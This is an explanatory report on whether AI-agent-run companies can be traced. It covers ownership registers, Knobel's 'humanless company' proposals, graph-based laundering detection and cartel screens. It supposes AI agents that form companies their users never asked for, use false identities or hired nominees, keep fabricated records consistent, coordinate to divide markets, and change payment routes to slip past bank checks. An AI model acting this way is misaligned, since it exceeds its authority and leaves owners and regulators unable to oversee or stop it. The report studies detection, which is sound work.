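Measuring recall requires companies whose true parent is already known. *α-Indirect Control in Onion-like Networks* (2021), a paper on ownership networks with many layers and loops, used the lists of subsidiaries that companies file with the American securities regulator. The simple method it included as a baseline had a recall of 38.4% when it could name one ultimate controlling entity and 38.8% when it could name ten. This small gain suggests that when the method's first guess was wrong, it usually hadn't found the right parent at all. Owners who are trying to hide should be harder to find than these corporate parents, which disclose their subsidiaries.

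Studies of hidden human owners count oddities in the records, because nobody has a comparable set of known answers to check against. Of the 6.1 million entities in Jofre and Knobel's data, 1.2 million, or 20%, had no individual owner on record, and 93% of those had no ownership record of any kind. Some were breaking the rules and others were exempt, because UK law doesn't require a name if nobody passes the threshold. One company listed 41 owners who each claimed between 25% and 50% of the votes, which adds up to at least 1,025%. Years earlier, Global Witness, another campaign group, had found more than 335,000 UK companies declaring that they had no owner above the threshold.

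Property records show the same weakness. Tax Policy Associates, a British think tank, examined UK property held by offshore companies and found that the human owner was hidden in 44% of cases, involving property worth about £190 billion. It thinks some of this is accidental and a significant proportion is intentional.

A false name may not attract the attention that a blank entry does. People who report a false owner often name an employee, according to Tax Policy Associates' *50,000 UK companies fail to declare their beneficial owner*, which gives the example of an oligarch whose personal chef holds the shares. PPE Medpro supplied protective equipment to the British government during the pandemic. Its entry at Companies House did not name Douglas Barrowman, who acknowledged in a BBC interview that he was its ultimate beneficial owner (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024).

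Jofre and Knobel warn that standard checks, which look for errors within one company's records, can miss a coordinated falsehood that several companies report consistently. AI agents would presumably be good at this, since software can easily keep fifty false histories in agreement, a task that is tedious for a person.

### Who has to report an owner now

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that evaluates how well countries apply its rules against money laundering, sets the international standard. Its Recommendation 24, tightened in March 2022, requires countries to give their authorities access to adequate, accurate and up-to-date information on companies' true owners. FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023) explains that countries may use a public register or another mechanism that is equally practical for investigators. The guidance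 recommends combining several sources, because countries that did so prevented misuse of companies more effectively than those relying on one.

#### The United States

The United States has largely abandoned its federal register of company owners. The Corporate Transparency Act required companies to report their owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit. An interim rule exempted American companies in March 2025, and the Treasury announced on 11 August 2026 that the exemption was permanent (*FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). FinCEN will also delete what Americans have already filed. Foreign companies that register to do business in the country must still report their foreign owners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the change would relieve millions of law-abiding business owners without compromising national security.

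Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz report in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* that the rule took effect on 14 August. State laws can still require disclosure. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke cites New York's LLC Transparency Act, which has applied since January 2026 to foreign LLCs registered to do business in the state.

FATF (2026), in an evaluation based on a visit in March 2026, rated American ownership transparency Low and placed the country in enhanced follow-up, according to *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026). *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (PYMNTS, 2026) also lists weak regulation of professionals outside the financial sector among the vulnerabilities. An American owner can use AI agents to run an ordinary Delaware LLC without reporting to any federal ownership database. A bank may know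 who the owner is, but a researcher comparing fifty such companies has no national list to start from.

#### The European Union

The EU's beneficial ownership registers still exist, but who may see them is disputed. Transparency International EU's *European Union's regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) describes how the access rules have changed. A 2015 directive created the registers but let members of the public see them only if they could show a "legitimate interest". A 2018 directive opened them to everyone, but in November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck that down as a disproportionate intrusion on privacy.

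The 2024 anti-money-laundering package keeps the legitimate-interest test but presumes that journalists, campaign groups and academics who work on money laundering pass it. Since 10 November 2026, registers have had to answer a request within 12 working days, or 24 with an extension. Police and other authorities get immediate access without alerting the company. Companies must report a change of owner within 28 days, and a bank that thinks an entry is wrong must ask its customer to correct it.

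Practice lags behind these rules. Transparency International Ireland's *TI tested access to beneficial ownership registers in 14 EU countries* (2025) reports that Ireland refused a test request. *Beneficial Ownership Gaps Mar Italy's Otherwise Solid FATF Scorecard* (2026) reports that FATF criticised Italy for blocking even law enforcement from its database. Member states have until July 2027 to put most of the new directive's provisions into national law, and RegFollower counted 11 that had not declared the first stage complete.

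Access to shareholder lists has also narrowed. Latvia published the personal details of shareholders in public limited companies, including minority shareholders, as a bulk download open to anyone. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union held on 3 September that EU law does not allow such unconditional publication. Knobel objects that nobody can confirm an ultimate owner without knowing who holds the shares at every layer in between. Bulk data matter especially for finding groups, because someone who may request only one company's file at a time must already know which companies to ask for.

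#### The United Kingdom

The UK has kept its register open and has started checking identities. Since 18 November 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity before taking up the post, and new PSCs within 14 days. A year later, Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reported that about 90% of live companies had complied and that the checks had led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data. Penalties have been light so far. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) announced its first convictions. The court fined the three directors between £80 and £307.

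These checks make it harder to use invented or stolen identities, including ones that an AI system fabricates. They establish only that the person on the form exists, so a real person who stands in for the owner, such as the oligarch's chef, would still pass.

### Knobel's humanless companies

All of these rules assume that there is a human to find. *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), an exploratory article by Knobel in ACAMS Today, considers what happens if there isn't. In its hypothetical example, somebody asks an AI agent to "design the most appealing shoe", and the agent decides on its own to sell the shoes to test their appeal. To get the company it needs, the agent could form one online under a false identity or buy a shelf company. The person who wrote the prompt didn't ask for a business and may not know that it exists.

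Knobel's last stage is the "humanless company", which AI agents create and run with no human in the ownership chain. Such companies might become legal if a tax haven recognised agents as persons. Knobel says they may already exist, since in many places nobody checks, but gives no example. Knobel shares LoPucki's worry that they would be hard to deter.

The remedy is a minimum-human requirement, under which every company would need at least one human, ideally resident in the country, whom the law could hold liable if nobody else was involved. This person would have to appear in person when the company was formed, perhaps before a licensed professional with something to lose. The check would apply again at every change of ownership, since otherwise an AI agent could buy a company that had already passed. The requirement would also put a human behind companies that own each other in a closed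 loop.

The main drawback is losing quick online registration, at least until somebody finds a reliable way to verify people remotely. EU law requires member states to let founders form private limited companies online, and in Estonia they can do it in under two hours. Knobel replies that a resident could easily visit a bank or a police station. That seems fair for most small business owners, who form a company once.

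Registration abroad, as in Hoel and Aguirre's Marshall Islands scenario, is harder to deal with. The EU package partly addresses this. By July 2027, member states must require foreign companies to register their beneficial owners before they open a bank account or buy property in the EU. This rule works only if the authorities reject entries that name no human, but EU registers currently have a procedure for accepting them. If a company can't identify an owner, the register records a statement saying so and the details of its senior managers. In an AI-run firm with widely spread shares, the senior manager might be software, or a person who has the title but no actual role.

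Knobel also concedes that an agent could hire a nominee to turn up in person, a gap Hoel and Aguirre also left open. Liability would give the nominee a reason to be careful, but perhaps not a strong enough one if the nominee has few assets and receives a large fee.

### The nominal human owner

Suppose one of the fifty suppliers belongs to a shop worker who paid for an AI service, formed the company in person with a valid passport, and owns every share. The worker receives the profits each month and isn't a front for anyone else, but has never given the AI agent an instruction and couldn't explain why it buys from one warehouse rather than another.

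Every method described so far would work as intended on this company. The records match, the ownership chain has one link, the identity check succeeds, and the company meets the minimum-human requirement. An investigator who suspected a nominee would correctly conclude that the listed owner was the real one. Ownership data would identify that person but would not show whether they had effective control.

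EU law would go further and treat the owner as being in control. Article 53 defines control as "the possibility" of exercising significant influence and imposing relevant decisions, and a sole shareholder has that possibility even if they never use it. By contrast, Knobel argues in a 2025 article for the Tax Justice Network that a founder who has no technical background and merely pays for the AI could not reasonably count as a beneficial owner on the basis of control, because they have no actual influence over the company's decisions. The disagreement is over whether control means a legal right or a practical ability. The legal right is a sensible basis for deciding whom to sue, since owners could otherwise escape liability by staying ignorant, but the test for a loss of human control should be practical ability.

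The rules on nominees leave the same gap. Article 53 defines a formal nominee arrangement as one in which a person or a legal entity gives the nominee instructions, and an AI agent is neither. If an agent told the shop worker what to sign, a lawyer would have to show that the instructions came from a company for the definition to apply.

The only human in a small AI-run firm may be a passive owner. Large companies have passive owners too, since most of their shareholders neither understand nor direct them, but they also have human managers who do, and a regulator can question those managers.

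Knobel proposes widening the definition of a beneficial owner to include anyone who benefits financially, as Colombia does for people with a right to dividends. Registers would then need information on assets, bank accounts and payouts. This would help with the shoe designer, where a human might collect the money without owning a share. For the shop worker, it would only confirm a name already on the register. It would also be less useful for firms that pay out very little, like the fifty suppliers, which spend much of their surplus on computing capacity. A company that never pays its owner is slightly suspicious, but many growing businesses reinvest everything.

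Changing the owner's incentives might do more. Knobel suggested in September 2026 that shareholders should be liable for a company's debts in proportion to their stake, instead of losing at most what they invested. The shop worker would then be liable for all the debts the agent ran up, and would have good reason to read its records or turn it off. Knobel's main argument is fairness, since shareholders' gains have no cap. He accepts that the details need more work. The change could discourage ordinary investment, and it wouldn't deter an owner who has nothing to lose.

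Inspectors could test control directly instead of inferring it. They could ask the owner to explain the last month's largest purchases, change one of the agent's instructions and halt all orders for a day. They would then check with the suppliers that the orders had stopped. An owner who leaves a good agent alone should be able to do all this with a little preparation. The explanation is the weakest part of the test, because the agent could write it for the owner to read out. None of the ownership rules above requires such a test. Delaware's draft comes closest, as applicants to its sandbox would have to swear that they can terminate the agent. The UK register alone has six million entities, so inspectors could test only a small sample, or firms already suspected for other reasons.

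## Finding laundering networks in payment data

A company register won't show a link between fifty suppliers that each have a different, genuine owner, but their bank payments might if the suppliers trade with one another or got their starting money from the same place. Banks already search payment records for groups of accounts that launder money together, and they have confirmed cases to learn from.

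### From single accounts to networks

Launderers bring illegal money into the financial system, move it through a series of accounts to hide where it came from, and then spend it as if it were legitimate. The middle stage, called layering, often relies on money mules, bank customers who receive money they didn't earn and pass it on. *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (Ahmad and Deodhar, 2026) reports that some mules take a cut, while a few never learn what their account was used for.

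Banks have mostly looked for laundering with fixed rules about a single payment or account. Mohamadi's *Developing Agnostic Network AI Models for Financial Crime Detection* gives the example of flagging any transaction above $10,000. Careful money mules escape such a rule when the threshold is high, but lowering it gives analysts more false alarms than they can handle.

Even a well-chosen threshold fails if each of a mule's payments looks ordinary. Ahmad and Deodhar give the example of a salary-sized credit, a transfer out on the same day and a cash withdrawal. The evidence is in the order of events (a quiet spell, a burst of money in, a matching burst out) and in links to other accounts. Researchers and some banks therefore began to treat accounts and the payments between them as a network and to look for suspicious shapes in it.

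### The shapes that launderers make

Altman, Blanuša and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models*, describe eight patterns, which they took from an earlier simulator. In all of them the launderer controls every account involved, sometimes through shell companies. The main ones are:

- Fan-out: one account pays two or more others. A fan-in is the reverse.
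- Scatter-gather: one account pays several intermediaries, which all pay the same final account.
- Cycle: the money passes through other accounts and returns to where it started.
- Stack: a set of accounts pays a second set, which pays a third. The layers form a chain that puts distance between the money and its origin.

In a small scatter-gather, account A might hold $27,000 from a fraud on Monday morning. Between 10:00 and 11:00, it sends $9,000 each to accounts B, C and D. By 17:00, each of these mule accounts has kept $500 and sent $8,500 to account E, which now holds $25,500.

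No payment exceeds $10,000, so Mohamadi's example rule would flag none of them. An analyst looking only at B's account might guess that the customer had sold one car and bought another. Looking at all five accounts, the analyst can see three apparently unrelated people doing the same thing on the same day for the same recipient.

Launderers can also spread a pattern over time and across currencies and payment methods. Altman and colleagues give the example of a cycle in which A pays C $1,400 by cheque on 3 May, C wires 1,200 Swiss francs to D on 1 June, and D pays A $1,100 by credit card on 7 July.

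The shape of a payment pattern is weak evidence of laundering on its own, because ordinary businesses produce the same shapes. An employer creates a fan-out every payday when it pays its staff, and a busy shop creates a constant fan-in as customers pay it. Detection software has to combine the shape with the amounts, the timing and what the bank knows about each customer.

### How a graph neural network scores an account

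A graph neural network (GNN) is a model that learns from a network's points and links together, which here are accounts and the payments between them. Each account starts with a list of numbers that describe it, such as its age, number of payments and average payment size. Each payment has numbers too, such as its amount and time.

The model then sends each account messages, which contain the numbers describing the accounts it has traded with. Some versions combine these with details of the payment, so that a large transfer at night carries a different message from a small one at noon. The model merges the messages with the account's own numbers to form an updated description. After a few rounds, a final step turns the description into a risk score between 0 and 1, either for an account or for a single payment.

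Altman and colleagues tested a design called the graph isomorphism network, as did van den Beukel, Rožanec and Varbanescu (2026), in *Tide*. Its update formula is:

*h*ᵥ′ = MLP((1 + ε)*h*ᵥ + Σ*h*ᵤ)

Here *h*ᵥ is the current description of account *v*, *h*ᵥ′ is the updated one, and Σ*h*ᵤ is the sum of its neighbours' descriptions. The number ε adjusts the weight of the account's own description. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small neural network that transforms the total.

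To work through one round by hand, suppose there are three accounts, where A has paid B and B has paid C. Each account has one feature, the number of times last month it forwarded most of a deposit within a day. This is 2 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C. Let ε be 0, and let this rule replace the MLP: halve the total, subtract 1, and turn any negative result into 0.

- A has one neighbour, B. Its total is 2 + 1 = 3, which becomes 0.5.
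- B has two neighbours, A and C. Its total is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, which becomes 2.
- C has one neighbour, B. Its total is 3 + 1 = 4, which becomes 1.

The risk score for each result *h* is 1/(1 + *e*^(1.5 − *h*)). The scores are about 0.27 for A, 0.62 for B and 0.38 for C. B forwarded money least often but has the highest score because it sits between two accounts that forwarded money more often. If A and C had never forwarded anything, B's score would be 0.18.

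In a second round, A would receive B's updated number, which already includes information from C. Each extra round therefore extends the reach by one step. Real models use much longer descriptions (128 numbers per account in Ahmad and Deodhar's model) and learn their weights instead of using made-up ones like those in this example.

Adding up information about an account's neighbours works less well when many of them are innocent. *SALT-GNN* (2026) gives the example of a suspicious payment, which is easy to isolate when the recipient gets few other payments but hard to isolate among many normal ones. In a simulation described in *AMLgentex* (2025), 98% of a normal account's neighbours were normal, but only 52% of a launderer's neighbours were launderers.

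### Learning with and without known crimes

In supervised detection, a GNN learns from data that include accounts or payments investigators have already labelled as criminal or innocent. Training adjusts the GNN's weights until its scores match the labels.

The labels come from past investigations, so they leave out whatever those investigations missed. Ahmad and Deodhar point out that an undetected mule ring is "taught to the model as normal". Their evaluation relies on the same investigations, so it can't measure how much this hurts detection.

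An anomaly detection model learns what typical activity looks like and flags departures from it. Mohamadi, who is developing such models, gives the example of a business account whose income is unusually high for its dealings with other accounts. This approach doesn't need labelled crimes for training, and it could catch a scheme that nobody has seen before. However, unusual payments are often innocent, as when somebody buys a house, so an analyst needs to know why the model flagged a case. Researchers also need some confirmed cases to test how well the model works.

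### Scores on simulated payments

Researchers mainly test detectors on simulations because privacy law and commercial secrecy keep most real payment data from them. Altman and colleagues built AMLworld, a virtual economy in which people and companies pay wages, buy supplies and sometimes commit crimes. The simulator tracks every dollar, so it can label every laundering payment. If a criminal pays B $100, B passes $50 of it to C, and C passes $25 of that to D, all three payments count as laundering.

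Researchers compared graph neural networks (GNNs) with gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The tree models work from a table with one row per payment, but analysts can add columns about the network, such as the number of cycles a payment belongs to. The researchers measured performance by F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) and is high only if both are high.

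On a medium-sized dataset with relatively frequent laundering, a basic GNN scored 42%, a more elaborate one 60%, and trees with network columns 66%. On a similar dataset with rarer laundering, the scores fell to 4%, 28% and 28%.

Those figures from 2023 now serve mainly as a baseline. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TransXion*, argue that older simulations make detection too easy because they repeat the same few network shapes, which a model can learn. Their dataset contains about 3 million payments, of which 1 in 653 is laundering. They altered existing examples of laundering networks to make them more varied. They also gave each account holder a profile, such as a type of business and a usual payment size, so that a detector could flag behavior that didn't fit it.

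Chen and colleagues ran the same five GNNs on several datasets and measured average precision, which summarises precision across all alert thresholds. A random ranking scores about the base rate, and a perfect one scores 1. The GNNs scored 0.97 to 0.99 on an older dataset called SAML-D, 0.40 to 0.67 on AMLworld, and 0.27 to 0.35 on TransXion. Adding the profiles slightly improved all four GNNs tested with them, raising the best score from 0.35 to 0.37. Chen and colleagues take the low scores as a sign of greater realism, though a dataset can also be hard in ways that real laundering isn't.

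Tide, the simulator by van den Beukel and colleagues, adds realistic timing. In its synchronised pattern, several apparently unrelated people deposit cash at nearly the same time, and one to six hours later each sends 85–95% of their deposit to the same recipient. In another pattern, a front business deposits cash at several banks and moves most of it abroad within hours. Tide also includes lawful activity with similar patterns, such as bursts of bill payments and series of payments along a supply chain.

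Tree-based models without direct access to the network data did best, with an average precision of 0.78 when 0.10% of transactions were illicit and 0.85 when 0.19% were. The best graph neural networks reached 0.70 and 0.76. Timing alone evidently provided much of the predictive information. Most models had a precision of only 2–12% at the threshold chosen for the comparison, although van den Beukel and colleagues note that a bank would choose its threshold differently.

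In *Hybrid Data can Enhance the Utility of Synthetic Data*, Chung, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained a graph neural network on about 524,000 transactions from a JPMorgan simulation covering 16 countries. Adding four public, real-world indicators for each country, including perceived corruption and GDP per person, raised F1 from 8% to 59% and accuracy from 65% to 83%.

The accuracy gain is less impressive than it sounds, because only 20% of the transactions were bad and a model that labelled every transaction good would have been 80% accurate. The labels were still simulated, and four indicators may do little more than identify the country. The result therefore shows that country data help predict this simulator's labels, which may not resemble real crime.

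### Why simulated scores may not carry over

The best method changes from one simulation to another. Adding network features to tree-based models produced the top scores on AMLworld, but on Tide it cut one such model's average precision from 0.78 to 0.21. A bank that chose its software using one of these comparisons might have picked a method that ranked among the worst in the other.

Designers also decide how hard the laundering in their simulations is to detect. Van den Beukel and colleagues treated an average precision above 0.90 as a reason to consider making the patterns harder to find. A model can also score highly because of an accident in the simulation's design. For instance, if only simulated criminals deposit cash, a model can succeed by flagging every cash deposit. Tide includes lawful cash deposits for this reason.

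High scores on a simulator's own data are weak evidence that a model will work on other data. *AMLNet* (Huda, Foo and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 of 0.90, but its test data came from the same generator as its training data. Even a change in how often laundering occurs can make a model fail. Altman and colleagues trained models on AMLworld data with frequent laundering, and several scored about zero on a small dataset where it was rarer, though they did far better on a medium-sized one.

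AMLworld matches some real statistics. Researchers who studied 180 million transactions at an Italian bank found two of the eight patterns in about 1 in 21,000 transactions, and AMLworld produces them at almost the same rate. But those researchers may have missed many cases, so both rates could be wrong. Nobody has checked Tide's patterns against real laundering.

### Results from banks

Ahmad and Deodhar used what they describe as five years of retail banking activity from the Reserve Bank Innovation Hub, part of India's central bank. The data cover about 94,000 labelled accounts, 2.6% of them confirmed mules. The models could use only what happened before investigators flagged each mule, because investigations leave traces, such as a frozen account, that would reveal which accounts were mules.

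The GNN found 337 of the 373 mules in the test set and raised 68 false alarms, giving a recall of 90% and a precision of 83%. The best tree model, which had no information about neighbours, found 222. However, one tree model had 99 correct alerts in its first 100, compared with 92 for the GNN. The GNN did better over the first 500 alerts, finding 340 mules compared with about 281 for the tree models. Network data seem to help most with mules whose own accounts look fairly normal, which is encouraging for detecting firms that each look normal.

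The test was easier than a bank's actual task in two ways. The test accounts were chosen at random instead of from a later period, so the results don't show whether the model could keep up with new schemes. Mules were also unusually common in the sample. At Inter, a Brazilian digital bank, *DELATOR* (2022) counted about two clients reported for suspected laundering for every 100,000 others. The same model would have much lower precision at that rate.

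*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in daily use at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. The system uses decision trees with 280 features, 47 of which describe a customer's connections. Analysts confirmed money mules in 61% of the alerts they reviewed under the old rules and 89% under the new system, while monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. If analysts reviewed every alert, confirmed mules rose from about 129 to about 269 a month.

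This is precision on live cases, which is better evidence than any simulation. Recall is unknown because nobody counts the mules the system misses. Each alert also came with an explanation written by a language model, which may have made some analysts more likely to confirm the alert.

Results on real data are not always this good. *Finding Money Launderers Using Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (Johannessen and Jullum, 2023) describes a GNN developed for a large network of customers at the Norwegian bank DNB. *Bruk av grafbasert maskinlæring til deteksjon av hvitvasking* (Johannessen, 2026) plots the models' average precision on a scale marked from 0.08 to 0.20. Precision in that range is far better than chance for such a rare crime, but far below the best scores on Tide.

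### Applying laundering detection to AI-run firms

A laundering detector should pass all fifty suppliers, because they aren't laundering money. Most of what such a detector relies on is missing.

Tide's mules forward nearly all the money they receive within hours and get nothing in return. A supplier also pays out most of what it takes in, but over weeks, to warehouses and carriers that provide services for the money. Its ratio of income to spending, and how quickly money moves through its account, would look like any other retailer's.

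Another difference is that the suppliers' money comes from people buying phone cases, not from crime. AMLworld's labels follow money from nine kinds of crime, including extortion and smuggling. OCBC's features include payments linked to people in suspicious transaction reports and the number of police orders a customer has received, but the police may never have heard of these suppliers.

The lack of confirmed cases rules out ordinary supervised learning. Researchers could simulate coordinated AI-run firms, but a model trained on those simulations would learn the researchers' guesses about how such firms behave. If any real groups already exist, they appear in the training data as normal customers, like the undetected mule rings Ahmad and Deodhar describe.

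Laundering patterns are also based on the assumption that one person or gang controls every account. Fifty suppliers whose agents have learned to respond to one another may have no central account that collects or distributes money. Each supplier also has thousands of ordinary customers, so a GNN that sums data from a supplier's neighbours would mostly capture information about them. Investigators could reduce this problem by keeping only payments between businesses.

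Anomaly detection doesn't need examples, but each supplier looks normal on its own, so the detector would have to score groups. Ahmad and Deodhar suggest scoring connected structures instead of single accounts, but leave this to future work. What counts as normal also changes. If most firms in a trade hand their decisions to agents over several years, a detector that the bank regularly retrains on recent data will come to classify this as typical. It could find an odd group within the economy, but it would be unlikely to reveal gradual disempowerment.

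Customer profiles may transfer better to AI-run firms. A company that sells $2 million of goods a year and pays no wages is unusual for its size, even if it has broken no law. AI might be running it, although a company that outsources all its work would look the same.

### Signals that could still work

Dense internal trade, synchronised activity, common funding and closed loops are four signs of a laundering network that don't depend on a crime, and each also occurs in lawful business.

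Dense internal trade is the easiest pattern to measure. Suppose the fifty suppliers make 20,000 payments to other businesses in a year, and 3,000 of these go to one another. If the fifty make up 1% of the businesses that such firms normally buy from, and each business is equally likely to be chosen, we would expect about 200 payments within the group, so the actual number is fifteen times higher than expected.

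Payment data could understate the true figure. The suppliers give each other generous credit, and a bank has no record of a purchase until the buyer pays. If two suppliers cancel their debts against each other, no payment appears, so investigators would need the invoices as well.

Corporate groups trade internally all the time. One subsidiary makes a product, another ships it and a third lends money to both. Payments between firms in a supply chain can be just as dense, particularly in a specialised industry where only a few firms make the parts.

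Synchronised activity is harder to interpret. Fifty companies that open bank accounts in the same week and pay their bills at the same minute every Tuesday might be following a common instruction. They might instead use the same accounting software or AI model, or receive their marketplace earnings on the same day. A shared departure from their usual schedule would be more informative. If all fifty paid the same warehouse nine days late in March, a payday or tax deadline would not explain it, though a billing fault at the warehouse might.

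Every company needs starting money, and the bank that opened its account should have a record of the first deposits. If one source funded all fifty suppliers, the payments would form a fan-out even if the companies never dealt with each other. Lenders, investors and franchisors also produce fan-outs. A chain of AI-run firms, each paying to set up the next, would be more unusual. An investigator could trace those payments back from firm to firm, which would help test LoPucki's prediction that such companies would copy themselves.

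Closed loops are a strong indicator of laundering, according to Altman and colleagues, but they can also arise in ordinary trade. One supplier might buy packaging from a second, which buys cables from a third, which rents storage from the first. In a laundering cycle, roughly the same sum circulates, less fees, whereas in a trading loop the amounts usually have little to do with one another, and goods or services move in the opposite direction to the payments. The fifty suppliers' invoices match their deliveries, so their loops would probably look like ordinary trade.

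Multiplying the four likelihood ratios would overstate the evidence against a group with all four signs, because the signs tend to occur together for innocent reasons. A franchise can have all of them. The franchisor may lend each shop its starting money, require it to buy from approved suppliers, collect fees on the same day each month and pay some of the money back as rebates. Tide's lawful activity includes supply chains but no franchises or corporate groups, so its results don't show how many false alarms these would cause.

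A more sensible procedure would be to find dense groups of firms first, then remove those with a known explanation, such as a shared parent company, a franchise contract or a common lender. Analysts could compare the remaining groups with firms of the same size in the same trade. This might work reasonably well for finding firms that are connected for no declared reason, but it wouldn't show whether AI runs them or whether a human can stop them.

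### When the target changes its behaviour

Launderers change their methods when banks catch them, and detectors trained on the old methods then work less well. *AMLgentex* simulated launderers who used three patterns for the first half of the period and then switched to new ones. Detection was generally better when the test data had more in common with the training data, but more overlap didn't always improve it.

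Chen and colleagues trained software to alter AMLworld's laundering so that a detector would find less of it. One GNN's average precision fell from 0.64 to 0.51. It fell to 0.43 when they trained the software against a tree model instead, so the changes also worked against a detector they weren't designed for. Changes made by a language model without feedback from a detector had mixed effects, and slightly improved one tree model's results.

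An AI-run firm might change how it pays without trying to hide anything. If a bank holds up certain payments for questioning, an agent that wants its orders to arrive on time has a reason to pay another way. Over many firms and months, this could remove the patterns that the bank's software was built to detect. Investigators should therefore prefer signals that are hard for a group to give up. A group that pools its resources has to move money, goods or credit between its members somehow, and stopping would lose it much of the benefit of being a group.

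The fifty suppliers also coordinate in ways that involve no payments between them. They stay out of each other's product lines and cut prices when an outsider appears. Even complete bank records would show no link between suppliers from this behavior. The evidence would be in their prices and in what each one chooses to sell.

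## Telling coordination from similar behaviour

Competition authorities have long searched prices and bids for signs of cartels, usually without knowing who the members are. They use screens, statistical checks that pick out markets or firms worth investigating. A high price makes a poor screen because high costs also raise prices, and outsiders rarely know a firm's costs. Economists have therefore looked for side effects of collusion that are easier to measure.

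### Prices that barely move

Members of a cartel have to agree on each new price, which is difficult and risky, so they may keep the old one when costs change. Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues (2005), in *A Variance Screen for Collusion*, measured this effect in a conspiracy to rig bids for frozen fish sold to a US defense agency. After the conspiracy collapsed, the average price of frozen perch fell by 16%, from $3.54 to $2.97 a pound. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the price varied, rose from about 8 cents to 28 cents. The price of fresh perch, the suppliers' main cost, became only about 50% more variable.

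The same economists then searched 279 petrol stations in Louisville, Kentucky, for groups of neighbouring stations with high, steady prices between 1996 and 2002, and found none. Either the stations were competing or the screen missed a cartel, and the economists had no confirmed case to check it against. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues also recount that in the 1970s the US Department of Justice had a unit that investigated identical bids and uncovered no conspiracies in six years. The economists ended up unsure whether screening was a good use of investigators' time.

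This screen would probably work less well on AI-run firms. It relies on agreement being difficult, and AI agents could renegotiate fifty prices every hour with almost no effort.

### Bids that only look competitive

In bid rigging, firms that appear to compete for a contract decide in advance who will win, and the others deliberately submit higher bids. *Machine learning with screens for detecting bid-rigging cartels* (Huber and Imhof, 2019) covers 584 Swiss tenders, mostly for road construction, involving four known cartels. The cartels rigged 51% of them, and the rest took place after a cartel had collapsed or an investigation had begun.

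The two clearest signs of rigging were bids that were close together and a winner's lead much larger than the gaps between the losing bids. Suppose four firms bid 100,000, 106,000, 107,000 and 108,000 francs to repair a road. The winner leads by 6,000 francs, but the gaps between the losing bids are only 1,000 francs. Both signs make sense if the losers knew the winning bid and aimed a little above it.

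Huber and Imhof trained models on three quarters of the tenders, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with 100 random splits. A combination of several models classified 84% of tenders correctly. It missed 17% of the rigged tenders and wrongly flagged 15% of the competitive ones. Flagging a tender only when the predicted probability of collusion was at least 70%, instead of 50%, reduced false alarms to about 10% but increased misses to about 30%.

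Those error rates produce a much larger share of false alarms when rigging is rare. If cartels had rigged 100 of 10,000 tenders, the original setting would flag 83 of them along with 1,485 of the 9,900 honest tenders. Only about 5% of the flagged tenders would be rigged, compared with about 85% when half of all tenders are rigged.

Detecting an unfamiliar cartel is harder still. In *Public procurement cartels*, Fazekas, Tóth and colleagues (2026) trained and tested models on contracts involving 73 cartels in seven European countries. When the training data could include other contracts from the same cartels, their best model was 84% accurate and wrongly flagged 11.5% of competitive contracts. On cartels absent from the training data, it was 72% accurate and wrongly flagged 43%. The second test is closer to finding coordinated AI-run firms, since investigators have no confirmed groups to train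 on.

Hermstrüwer and Imhof describe on the site ProMarket a test on nearly 30,000 bids from six jurisdictions. Models trained on foreign cartels classified almost 90% of Finnish bids correctly when they followed firms over time, compared with 76% when they considered each tender separately. But the models did worse than a coin flip on a 1980s cartel that supplied milk to schools in Ohio. Its members mostly held back bids and divided the market, so there were few fake bids to find. The fifty suppliers also divide a market, so a screen for fake bids would find little there.

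It is hard to know how well these methods work in everyday enforcement because, according to the OECD, competition authorities rarely publish how often their screens succeed, even when they disclose that they use them.

### Firms that keep meeting

The Ohio cartel was easier to find from the pattern of who bid against whom. Wachs and Kertész (2019), in *A network approach to cartel detection in public auction markets*, drew a network of firms, linking two firms if they had bid for the same contract. The strength of a link was the number of contracts both firms bid for divided by the number that at least one of them bid for. If one firm bid for eight contracts and another for six, with four in common, the strength was 4/10, or 0.4.

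Wachs and Kertész then used software to search for groups of firms with strong links. They scored each group on coherence, which is high when its internal links are about equally strong, and on exclusivity, the share of its members' total link strength that comes from links within the group. Firms that often bid against each other and seldom against outsiders have more chance to build trust and to punish anyone who undercuts the others. The researchers shuffled bidders among contracts to see what scores chance alone would produce, and called a group suspicious if both its scores were high by comparison.

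In Ohio, this method flagged the cartel in nine of the ten years. It also flagged 22 of the 176 other groups, or 12.5%, so the known cartel accounted for only nine of the 31 flags. Some of the other flagged groups might have been cartels that nobody caught.

Wachs and Kertész also analysed nearly 150,000 public contracts in Georgia, where the competition authority had not confirmed any procurement cartels. When only group members bid, suspicious groups charged an average of 93.8% of the buyer's maximum price, compared with 91.4% for other groups. Suspicious groups were also about half as likely to include a firm that had formally challenged another member's contract, though this difference was not statistically significant when the analysis included groups with fewer contracts. The results are consistent with collusion but can't establish a false alarm rate, because nobody knows which groups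 colluded.

A network like this would miss the fifty suppliers if it linked companies that sell the same product, because no two of them do. Wachs and Kertész acknowledge that some cartels stay out of each other's markets entirely. An analyst would have to look for missing links instead. Suppose each supplier sells 10 of 500 possible product lines. If they chose at random, we would expect about 245 cases in which two of them sold the same line, but there are none. Honest sellers avoid crowded lines too, so the analyst would have to check whether the fifty avoid one another more than they avoid outsiders of the same size.

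### Software that learns to charge more

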